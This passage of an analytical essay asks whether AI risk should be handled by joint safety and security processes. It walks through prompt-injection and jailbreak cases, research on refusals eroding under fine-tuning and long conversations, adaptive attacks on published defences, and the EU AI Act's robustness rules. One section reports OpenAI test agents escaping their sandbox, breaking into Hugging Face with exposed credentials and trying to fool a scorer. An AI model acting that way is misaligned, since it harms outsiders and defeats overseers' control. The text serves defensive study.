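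Paul (2015) writes in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* that safety engineers traditionally left malevolent behaviour out of their work. He thinks the September 11 attacks and Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, changed this. The University of York's guidance on robots and autonomous systems, *Impact of security on safety*, asks engineers to consider attacks at every stage of safety assurance, because an attack can create a hazard.

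Two older schemes help to place the three cases. In *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (1992), Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson call a system safety-critical if its failure can harm us directly, and security-critical if its failure helps others to harm us. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet wrote *The SEMA referential framework* (2010) to prevent misunderstandings among the professions that protect critical infrastructure. They classify a risk by whether its cause is accidental or malicious, and whether it comes from the system or its environment.

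| Case | Direct harm, or help to others who do harm | Accidental or malicious | Source of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dangerous advice to a distressed person | Direct harm, so safety-critical | Accidental | The system |
| B: a jailbreak by an account holder who wants to hurt others | Help to the account holder, so security-critical | Malicious | The environment at first, then the system |
| C: hidden instructions on a web page | Security-critical if the agent sends files to a stranger, safety-critical if it deletes them | Malicious | The environment |

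The test from Burns and his colleagues works well for Case B. It classifies the chatbot as security-critical without treating a paying customer as an intruder, and it gives the same answer if the customer asks for harmful help in plain words. But the test classifies systems rather than incidents, and a general-purpose chatbot is both safety-critical and security-critical. The two-axis scheme has more trouble with Case B because the attack goes from the account holder to the model, and the harm then goes from the model to other people. A team that studied only one of these steps would miss part of the problem.

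### Two aims and two threat models

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Safety aims to protect people from the system, and security aims to protect the system from attackers. The two fields also have different threat models, because safety researchers mostly study failures that nobody is trying to cause, while security researchers assume an adversary.

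Qi and colleagues don't want to abolish these differences, but they want everyone who manages AI risk to name both safety and security as aims, because people who name only one may neglect the other. Researchers might call for "AI safety" rules and assume these cover attacks, while officials used to a narrower meaning leave attacks out. Translation makes this worse, since Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both.

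The two aims also lead to different conclusions about jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues count breaking a safeguard as a security failure even when the resulting harm is modest, as when a jailbroken model gives impractical bomb instructions. Learning to protect safeguards now should help when models become more capable. They also defend refusal training, which critics call worthless because attackers can get past it, on the grounds that it still reduces accidental harm. Developers should therefore measure its performance separately with ordinary users and with adversaries.

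Their discussion of malicious use gives the best argument for joint work. The developer has to protect the model's refusals as well as train them, and a safety team that lacks a security team's knowledge of attackers may build a safeguard that fails against the people it most needs to stop. Still, two teams that cooperate closely could consider both aims, so this argument alone is not enough to show that a single process is needed.

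### A joint analysis of Case C

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its security extension, STPA-Sec, covers deliberate causes as well as accidental ones. A team could apply the two to Case C as follows.

1. **Name the losses.** One is that the user loses control of private files. The team then describes the state of the system that could lead to this loss, which is that the agent sends a file to someone the user did not choose.
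2. **Draw who controls what.** The user instructs the agent, the agent operates the tools that read and send files, and the results come back as feedback. The web page belongs in the drawing only as a source of information. If its text can direct the tools, the page's author has become a second user.
3. **Ask how each command could go wrong.** STPA has four standard possibilities. The agent might send a file when it shouldn't, or fail to ask for an approval that it needs. It might send the file too early, before the user has confirmed. It might also continue for too long, for example by sharing a folder after the job is over.
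4. **Ask why.** The user may have two contacts with the same name, or the confirmation screen may show the name of the file but not the recipient. STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes, such as the hidden instructions. An attacker could also use an address that looks like a colleague's, so that the user approves it.
5. **Set requirements.** A separate program, which the model cannot overrule, could compare every recipient with a list that the user has approved. The confirmation screen could show the full address.

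The address check would stop both the hidden instructions and the mix-up between contacts, if the list distinguishes them. A security team that searched web pages for malicious text would probably not have noticed the confirmation screen.

However, STPA does not estimate how often each cause will occur. This spares the team from comparing the frequency of accidents with the difficulty of attacks, but the team still has to decide what to fix first.

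The method also helps less with Case B. The loss is that someone uses the model's help to injure people. The causes include a disguised request, a plain request that the model wrongly grants, and a series of questions that each look innocent. The analysis would describe the weakness well but would not repair it.

### When safety and security measures conflict

If the filter that checks a chatbot's replies crashes, the chatbot can "fail open" and continue without it, or "fail closed" and stop. Security engineers would usually prefer it to stop, since an attacker might crash the filter on purpose. But stopping could cut off the distressed person in Case A at a bad moment, and it could let an attacker who can crash the filter shut down the service for everybody. Railways have a similar problem, because shutting down a service that is under attack can deprive signallers and drivers of information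 they need for safety.

Engineers who design fault-tolerant systems often plan a sequence of responses to successive failures. In one sequence that Rushby describes, the system must keep working fully after the first and second failures, but after the third it only has to reach a safe state. A chatbot could similarly switch to a backup filter if its main one failed, and if the backup failed too, offer only fixed replies that include crisis contacts. Neither the safety team nor the security team would get its first choice, but the arrangement would address the losses that both care about.

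Safety and security engineers can also disagree about openness. Safety engineers want to publicise a fault so that others can avoid it, while security engineers may want to keep it quiet until somebody has fixed it. Qi and colleagues give the example of nuclear cooperation, where the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, because sharing security techniques could expose its own weaknesses. A joint team could tell users immediately what kind of advice they should not rely on, and give the wording of the jailbreak only to people who can work on a repair.

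Logs help investigators after both accidents and attacks, but they contain private conversations that an attacker might steal. In Case A, the log would record what a person said in a crisis. One compromise is to delete unflagged conversations soon, keep flagged ones longer, and limit who can open those.

Conflicts in training are harder to settle. Qi and colleagues explain that training a model to withstand attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Rushby describes a comparable problem in hardware. Engineers can arrange four copies of a component to survive one copy that misbehaves in any way, but this arrangement fails if two copies stop. They can instead arrange them to survive as many as three copies that stop, but no other kind of failure. A joint process can't remove a trade-off like this, but it can give one person the job of comparing both options against the same list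 of losses.

### A break-in with no outside attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could exploit software flaws, so it ran them in an isolated environment without some of the usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the internet through flaws in a shared internal service and found login credentials left exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, they used these credentials and further flaws to enter parts of Hugging Face's systems and download four private code repositories.

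METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198.

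The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the automatic scorer in order to fool it. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so its account is somewhat independent. But its investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's text.

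Hugging Face suffered a security breach in which an intruder used stolen credentials to take private code. From OpenAI's side, its own system had caused unintended harm to an outsider, the kind of event safety engineers try to prevent. The two-axis scheme therefore classifies the event differently for each company, because for OpenAI the risk came from its own system, and for Hugging Face it came from the environment. Neither "accidental" nor "malicious" quite fits, because the break-in took many deliberate steps but the agents were pursuing a test score.

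OpenAI's own description of the event changed too. OpenAI (2026) called it a "security incident" in its first notice, on July 21. Five weeks later, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) described the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

A joint process would have started from a loss, such as a test harming somebody outside the company. It could then have listed possible causes, such as an intruder taking over an agent, an administrator's mistake, or a persistent model with an impossible task. The lessons OpenAI drew afterwards cover both security and alignment. It wants several independent barriers around its tests, and it found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions, which reinforced the behaviour. Both the barriers and the training need to improve, because stronger barriers would not change the models'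 inclination to look for a way out, and better training would not fix weaknesses that other attackers could use.

OpenAI had some warning. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in the same kind of test. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about, and OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. The repairs had not changed the models' tendency to look for a route to the internet, and agents reached it again the next day by a different one.

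In a joint review, someone might have asked about that tendency. But that is easier to say in hindsight, and a joint team could have made the same decision as the on-call staff did in June.

### Whether anyone would own the result

The incident also supports critics of the joint position, who worry that teams sharing responsibility for a problem may each wait for another to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. An internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not always fit "neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that responding may take several specialist teams.

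Critics also worry that one field will absorb the other. American makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks, but Qi and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress added a legal requirement in 2022. Qi and colleagues also searched one developer's 2023 technical report on its language model and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. Security can also displace safety, if a team that cares only about strong defences rejects cheap measures that would prevent accidents but would not stop a determined attacker.

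Regulation can also make a merger difficult. In Britain, safety engineers must reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", and Menon and Vidalis, of the University of Hertfordshire, point out that cybersecurity is regulated very differently. A merged team would still have to satisfy both sets of rules.

Supporters can reply that a company can analyse losses together and still make one person responsible for each, with the authority to stop work. OpenAI plans to do part of this. The company says it will specify which teams must respond to misaligned behaviour and who may pause the work. If its monitoring raises a severe alert and the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They can follow this rule without deciding whether the alert concerns safety or security.

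OpenAI also says that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is its own estimate, made after the event. The new procedure will be part of its "AI Safety Incident Response Plan", and that name will not ease the concern that safety will absorb security.

To guard against absorption, a company can report its results for ordinary users and for adversaries separately, so that a good score on one does not hide a poor score on the other. It can also keep two analyses and cross-check them, as *SaSeVAL* describes for cars. Lin and colleagues recommend mixed teams of safety engineers, security experts, lawyers and social scientists. EU lawmakers put robustness and cybersecurity together in Article 15 of the AI Act. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model may have only one person for both safety and security, who would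 find a single list of losses easier to maintain than two separate analyses.

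## What changes when someone attacks on purpose

Whether a company can manage accidents and attacks with a single list of losses depends partly on whether attackers find failures that ordinary users would never come across, or just find the same failures sooner and more often. If they find the same failures, a safety team that tested widely enough would eventually see everything that a security team sees. Researchers have studied how safeguards fail both with and without someone trying to defeat them, and MLCommons has compared the two in the same systems.

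### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Companies often adapt a general-purpose model to their product by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the work it will do. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether a model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 score each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of instructions and answers.

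After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of harmless examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst harmfulness score to 31.8% of the harmful instructions. The unmodified model did so for 1.8% in another part of the study, but its system prompt was probably different, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. Mixing 250 to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour into the harmless data only reduced the 31.8% to about 20%. Deliberately fine-tuning the same model on 100 harmful examples raised the figure to 91.8%.

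Later experiments found the same weakening with other data and newer models. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reported it after training on maths problems, sentiment labels or computer code. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), training on a harmless dataset called Dolly substantially raised the harmfulness scores of three models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

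Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report a larger effect from less data. They started with models that gave unsafe answers to almost none of the harmful requests. Fine-tuning these models on 100 harmless examples raised the rate of unsafe answers to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%, so a customer who checked only whether the model still did its job might not notice a problem.

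One explanation for such losses was that a few unusual training examples conflict with the refusal training and overwrite it. Guo and colleagues tested this by comparing the examples that conflicted most, the ones that conflicted least, and a random set. All three did comparable damage. They think refusal depends on a small part of the model near its output, which connects recognising a harmful request to declining it. After the harmless training, the internal signal for refusing was still there, but the signal for complying had become stronger. This would explain why a few safety examples can restore the refusals, and why starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-like phrase cut the unsafe rate by 50% without retraining. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) mentions a related idea, that refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an answer.

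The weakening is common but doesn't always happen. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical versions of several models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical versions were less safe in three model families and consistently safer in one. In another family, the effect depended on the model's size.

In most of these tests, somebody still sends a harmful request, usually in plain words, but nobody has set out to weaken the safeguard. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high school students and trusts the original developer's safety work. They also point out that an attacker could use the same effect by looking for the harmless data that weakens the safeguard most. That data would pass a check for harmful training data, and the result would look like the tutoring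 company's mistake.

### Long conversations

The second kind of failure without an attacker resembles Case A, in which a distressed person receives dangerous advice after a long conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged, without giving figures, that the company's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

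OpenAI has since given some figures, all from its own tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI said that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then announced in May that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It did not give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative gain, the rate could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The two announcements are also hard to reconcile without knowing how difficult each set of test conversations was.

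Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, give complete figures, but for a user who is trying to cause harm. They tested three open-weight models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building a weapon. A second copy of the same model played the user and kept pursuing the original aim, and a separate classifier labelled every answer safe or unsafe. They ran 2,500 long conversations for each model and request, and also followed every branch of shorter conversations.

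| Point in the conversation | Share of answers that the classifier labelled safe |
|---|---|
| First answer | 85–100% |
| Sixth answer | 38–61% |
| Fifty-first answer | 15–44% |

The simulated user's messages looked safer to the classifier as conversations went on, while the model's answers got worse. Salmani and Lewis suspect that earlier requests and the model's partial concessions stay in the conversation and make the next concession more likely. They caution that a message can look harmless and still pursue a harmful aim.

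If the proposed mechanism is right, it could operate without malice, since a distressed person who keeps returning to the same subject also builds up a history of partial concessions. But the simulated user is adversarial throughout, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline would happen with an ordinary person. *How (not) to hack AI?* criticized the neglect of adversaries who simply keep talking, and the experiment begins to address that gap.

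### One failure in 10,000

A rare failure matters more when somebody is looking for it. Suppose a safeguard fails on one in 10,000 requests for harmful help, and one in 1,000 ordinary conversations contains such a request. A million conversations then contain 1,000 of these requests. The expected number of failures is 0.1, and the chance of even one is about 10%, so a safety team that monitored all million conversations would probably see nothing wrong.

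Now suppose that one person makes 20,000 attempts, each with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. Software that made an attempt every ten seconds would finish in a little over two days.

In this version the attacker makes more attempts than everybody else combined, but does not reveal a new kind of failure. Improving the safeguard would reduce failures from both ordinary use and the attack. If it failed once in 100,000 attempts instead, the expected number of failures among ordinary users would drop to 0.01, and the attacker's chance of success to about 18%.

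However, real attackers' attempts aren't independent, because attackers notice which wordings came close and build on them. If the chance of success starts at 1 in 10,000 per attempt and doubles after every 1,000 attempts, the attacker reaches the same 86% chance of at least one success after about 4,300 attempts.

Sharing successful attacks makes a bigger difference. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that one wording in 10,000 gets past the safeguard every time. Once someone finds and posts that wording, 1,000 people can each send it once and get 1,000 harmful answers.

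| Who is asking | Dangerous requests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, in a million conversations | 1,000 | 0.1 | About 10% |
| One attacker making independent attempts | 20,000 | 2 | About 86% |
| One attacker who learns | 4,300 | 2 | About 86% |
| People who copy a working prompt | 1,000 | 1,000 | Certain |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what a safety team's failure rate leaves out. Any such rate is an average over some set of requests, in this case the wordings that ordinary people use. Attackers look for wordings outside that set. More testing on ordinary conversations would make the estimate of 1 in 10,000 more precise, but it wouldn't help much in predicting what attackers will find.

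### Defences that had passed their tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of their inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. But researchers usually test such defences on a fixed list of known attack prompts, or with general search software that nobody has adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

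The results were similar for quite different kinds of defence:

- Two defences add instructions or markers that remind the model what the user asked for. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adapted ones more than 95%.
- One defence trains the model on examples of prompt injection. The success rate went from 2% to 96%.
- Four defences are separate filters that look for attacks. Three of them failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%.
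- One defence runs the model a second time on a hidden task and compares the results. Attacks got past it 76% of the time when the attacking software knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when it knew how the defence worked.

The last pair of figures shows roughly what knowledge alone adds. An ordinary user who stumbles on a failure doesn't have that knowledge.

More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break the defences. On a selected subset of the tests, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

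Another of the study's findings favours the view that attackers exploit the same weakness as before. For defences that rely on instructions, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence and without it. The defences had apparently stopped the testers' prompts from exposing the weakness without removing it. The underlying fault may well be the one a safety team would want to fix, but the team's usual evidence, a low failure rate on a fixed set of tests, would have suggested that it was already fixed.

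Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken and deliberately ignored how hard it was to break. The attacking software often got feedback that a real attacker might lack, such as a filter's confidence score. A commercial service can also ban an account that sends thousands of suspicious messages. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they stop careless or unsophisticated attackers.

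### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to measure how hard it is to jailbreak a model by recording how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's Xander Davies gave some of these times in a talk in December 2025. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, says a universal jailbreak has to keep getting accurate harmful help from the model through the many exchanges that a complicated task requires, so a single offensive reply does not count.

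His team broke one model in about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 42 times as long. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* cites a similar "roughly 40-fold" improvement from AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report. The institute still broke every model it tested.

The times varied widely around the average. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful content. Jailbreaking the latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the progress to the money and effort companies have spent on particular dangers, for example on separate filters, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a competition that AISI ran with the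 security company Grey Swan, models' scores on a test of general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

These times also show the limits of treating attacks as repeated independent attempts. Making 20,000 attempts in seven hours requires one every 1.3 seconds, and someone making one a minute would make only 420. Experts who break a model that quickly by hand must be using what they know about how models work to choose wordings that succeed far more often than 1 time in 10,000.

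Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and he expects attackers to become more sophisticated as defences improve. Seven hours in 2025 would therefore not be comparable to seven hours a year later. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it says produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As software does more of the work, expert hours become less useful to developers as a measure of the resources an attack requires.

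### The same requests, plain and disguised

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, which produced the comparison between plain and disguised requests in the first section, bears most directly on whether attackers reveal different failures. It keeps the hazard constant and changes only the attack. Maple and colleagues chose 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and sent each one both plain and disguised. They call the difference in safe answers the "resilience gap":

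resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

The overall gap was 7.57 percentage points, but it varied a great deal between hazards.

| Hazard | Gap in percentage points | Unsafe answers, plain requests | Unsafe answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
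| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All 11 hazards | 7.57 | 11.08% | 18.65% |

Eight systems each answered 24 plain prompts per hazard, giving 192 answers, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe answers. A safety team that looked only at plain requests might reasonably have moved on to another problem, although attackers got an unsafe answer about one time in six. Maple and colleagues explain that the systems refuse these requests most reliably when they recognise them, so an attack that disguises the request has more refusals to turn into unsafe answers.

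For suicide and self-harm, the hazard in Case A, the systems by contrast gave almost as many unsafe answers to plain requests as to disguised ones, so most of what the attacks showed was already visible without them. Whether attackers reveal new failures may therefore depend on the type of harm. They reveal many more for violence and weapons, the category that includes Case B, but very few for self-harm, at least in single exchanges.

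The type of attack also mattered. Role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rate was 12.0% to 14.9% for attacks that only change the surface of the text, for example with unusual characters. Some of those may have failed because the system could not understand the request, which is a weak safeguard.

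A similar doubt applies to the three larger systems that were safer under attack than without it. They may have learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse anything written that way. This would stop many attackers, but the systems could also refuse a novelist who writes in the same style, and they would still give unsafe answers to plain requests. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading the scores together with measures of what the system can still do, because a system that does nothing would score as perfectly safe.

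The absolute percentages are rough. On a sample that people had labelled, the automated judges missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Judges with those error rates would have reported an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% for any system, but the highest rate for any hazard was 22.66%, so the error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. Presumably the labelled sample was harder to judge than the rest. The comparison between plain and disguised requests is more reliable than either percentage alone, although the judges may make more mistakes with disguised ones.

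MLCommons tests models only with attacks that others have already described. It keeps the exact prompts secret so that developers can't train their models to pass the test, but it doesn't adapt the attacks to each system as Nasr and colleagues did. Its results under attack are closer to how a model would do against people who copy jailbreaks than against an expert who spends a few days attacking it.

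### A safety case that starts from the attacker's effort

AISI published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse in May 2025. Safety cases come from safety engineering, but this one is based on how much effort an attacker needs, which is the kind of evidence a red team produces. The car industry's ratings of attack feasibility are also based partly on time and expertise, but they don't estimate harm.

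To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people a year want a chatbot's help making a weapon, and that one in ten of them could do something dangerous with it.

1. **Without safeguards**, the help takes minutes to get, and 900 of the 1,000 persist long enough. Ninety of them could do something dangerous.
2. **With safeguards**, a red team finds that an expert needs seven hours. The developer estimates that ordinary people would need several days and that only ten of the 1,000 would keep going. One of them could do something dangerous.
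3. **The developer compares that one person with the level of risk it has decided to accept**, much as a car maker compares test results with an acceptance criterion.

The second step assumes that everyone has to find their own jailbreak. If somebody posts a universal one, the effort falls back to minutes until that jailbreak stops working. A single week would let through 1/52 of the original 90 people, or about 1.7, which is more than in the rest of the year. So the safety case is valid only if the developer finds and fixes public jailbreaks quickly enough.

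The least well-supported estimate in the argument is how many people would give up. Red teams can measure how long experts take, but would-be poisoners are hard to survey about how long they would keep trying. Writing the argument out lets a critic dispute that one estimate and see how much the conclusion changes. If 50 people persisted instead of ten, five could do something dangerous, and the developer would need a stronger safeguard or a better reason to accept the risk.

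The developer needs the red team's hours to estimate the second step. Those hours are hard to interpret without also asking, as a safety engineer would, how much harm is acceptable, because seven hours might be plenty for rude jokes and far too little for biological weapons.

### Tests that one team would skip

A developer that treated jailbreaks only as safety hazards would probably measure how often its model fails on the requests people usually send. It would have less reason to pay experts to study the safeguard and work around it, record how long they take, or watch for a prompt that has begun to spread. It might also accept a defence because it did well on a fixed test, as the inventors of most of the 12 defences did.

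A developer that treated jailbreaks only as security threats would miss different problems. Security teams start from an attacker, and a tutoring company that fine-tunes a model on maths problems isn't one. The team might therefore never check whether refusals survive ordinary customisation or weeks of conversation with a distressed person. It might also leave out plain requests, which a model can answer harmfully without being jailbroken. In the MLCommons results, 14.06% of answers about suicide and self-harm were unsafe without a jailbreak, and 16.05% were unsafe under attack. A team that looked only at the second figure might have concentrated on detecting jailbreaks.

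Both teams could miss some combinations of conditions. MLCommons excludes long conversations and changes to a model's weights, and Salmani and Lewis tested models without further fine-tuning. A developer cannot use these separate results to calculate how often a customised model would fail in a long conversation with a persistent user.

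## How the EU AI Act divides robustness from cybersecurity

The European Union's AI Act also separates accidents from attacks. Article 15 requires AI systems that the law classifies as "high-risk" to be accurate, robust and secure. Robustness covers accidental failures, and cybersecurity covers deliberate attempts to cause them. Most chatbots are not high-risk, and the law has different rules for the general-purpose models behind them. For these models, the Act's preamble puts jailbreaks under cybersecurity, but the code of practice that developers can follow to comply puts them under safety.

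### Accidents and attacks in Article 15

An AI system is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product that needs an independent check, such as a medical device. It is also high-risk if people use it in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring or law enforcement, and it poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the examples of systems for university admissions and for judging creditworthiness. The main duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

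*Article 15*, as worded on the European Commission's page, separates robustness from cybersecurity by cause. Paragraph 4 requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 requires it to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting a vulnerability.

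Suppose a university uses an AI system to rank applicants. If a scanner misreads a grade and the system puts a weak candidate at the top, the failure falls under paragraph 4. If the candidate hides a line in a personal statement that tells the system to rank them first, the manipulation falls under paragraph 5. The hidden line works like the instructions on the web page in Case C.

Paragraph 5 also names the kinds of attack that providers must address where appropriate, including tampering with training data, stealing confidential information, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Jailbreaks are not on the list, and "mistake" is an awkward word for them, since a jailbroken model's answer may be correct. The list ends with "model flaws", which Nolte and colleagues find vague and say has no established meaning in machine learning. They suggest reading it as flaws that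 let someone exploit a weakness specific to AI, which would include unreliable refusals.

They also propose deciding whether a weakness is specific to AI by asking whether it would disappear if the model were replaced with a program that follows fixed rules written by people. A program that ranked applicants by adding up their grades would ignore a hidden instruction, so susceptibility to such instructions is specific to AI. A stolen administrator password would work against either system.

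The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU has moved their start from August 2026 to December 2027 for standalone systems such as the university's, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, quotes the legal consultant Andres Ojaver, who attributed the delay to slow work on technical standards and to supporting infrastructure that was not ready. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

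### How attacks became a separate subject

The division is fairly recent. Nolte and colleagues trace it to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, on which the Act builds. The guidelines' principle of "technical robustness and safety" included resilience to attacks and did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 white paper still put attacks under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission first separated accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in its 2021 draft law, which moved attacks to cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the preamble still follows the older arrangement, with "technical robustness" including resilience against attempts to alter how a system is used.

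So the EU started with something close to the joint approach and gave it up. Nolte and colleagues think one purpose of Article 15 was to advance the EU's wider cybersecurity agenda, which may partly explain the change.

The change created a conflict with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cybersecurity as the activities necessary to protect network and information systems, their users and others from cyber threats. A cyber threat is any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt those systems, whether or not anybody intends it. Under that definition, an employee deleting a database by mistake is a cybersecurity matter, just as a thief deleting it on purpose is, but the AI Act would treat the employee's mistake as a matter of robustness.

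Both definitions matter under Article 42 of the AI Act, which allows a certificate from a Cybersecurity Act scheme to show that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirement. Nolte and colleagues warn that this may make the requirement ambiguous. A certificate for the university's system might, for example, cover protection against the accidental loss of applications, which paragraph 5 does not require. But the certificate counts only towards cybersecurity, so the provider would presumably have to demonstrate the same protection again under paragraph 4.

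### A stricter standard for accidents

The Act appears to hold providers to a higher standard for accidents than for attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attackers, with technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues describe the standard for attacks as slightly lower and think the difference may be deliberate, because a provider has more control over faults in its own system than over what outsiders do.

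This reasoning fits the scanner better than it fits refusals. A provider can't control who attacks its system, but it has as much control over an unreliable refusal in Case B as in Case A. The difference in wording could also give a provider a reason to call a failure an attack when the cause is unclear. An investigator who found odd text in a personal statement might not be able to tell whether it was a formatting error or a trick.

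The gap may be small in practice. Nolte and colleagues point out that providers must take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance the Act's requirements against each other, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A regulator would have trouble reconciling a literal reading of "as resilient as possible" with these provisions. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also argues for adjusting controls, including those for robustness and cybersecurity, in proportion to the risk.

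Another difference is that paragraph 4 calls for "technical and organisational measures", while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Staff training, an organisational measure, is as useful against attackers as against mistakes. Nolte and colleagues note that organisations using a high-risk system must take both kinds of measure to follow its instructions, which makes the omission less serious.

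Article 15 applies to whole systems, while machine learning researchers mostly study models. Nolte and colleagues read the article as requiring providers to assess each component, including the model, and then combine the results. This leaves room for defences outside the model. Before the Act became law, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2023) concluded that a system could meet the cybersecurity requirement despite the limitations of methods for securing AI models, if other measures reduced the risks enough. A university screening applicants, for example, could give the system only the grades and have people read the personal statements. But the Centre added that compliance might not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies.

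### Is the account holder an "unauthorised third party"?

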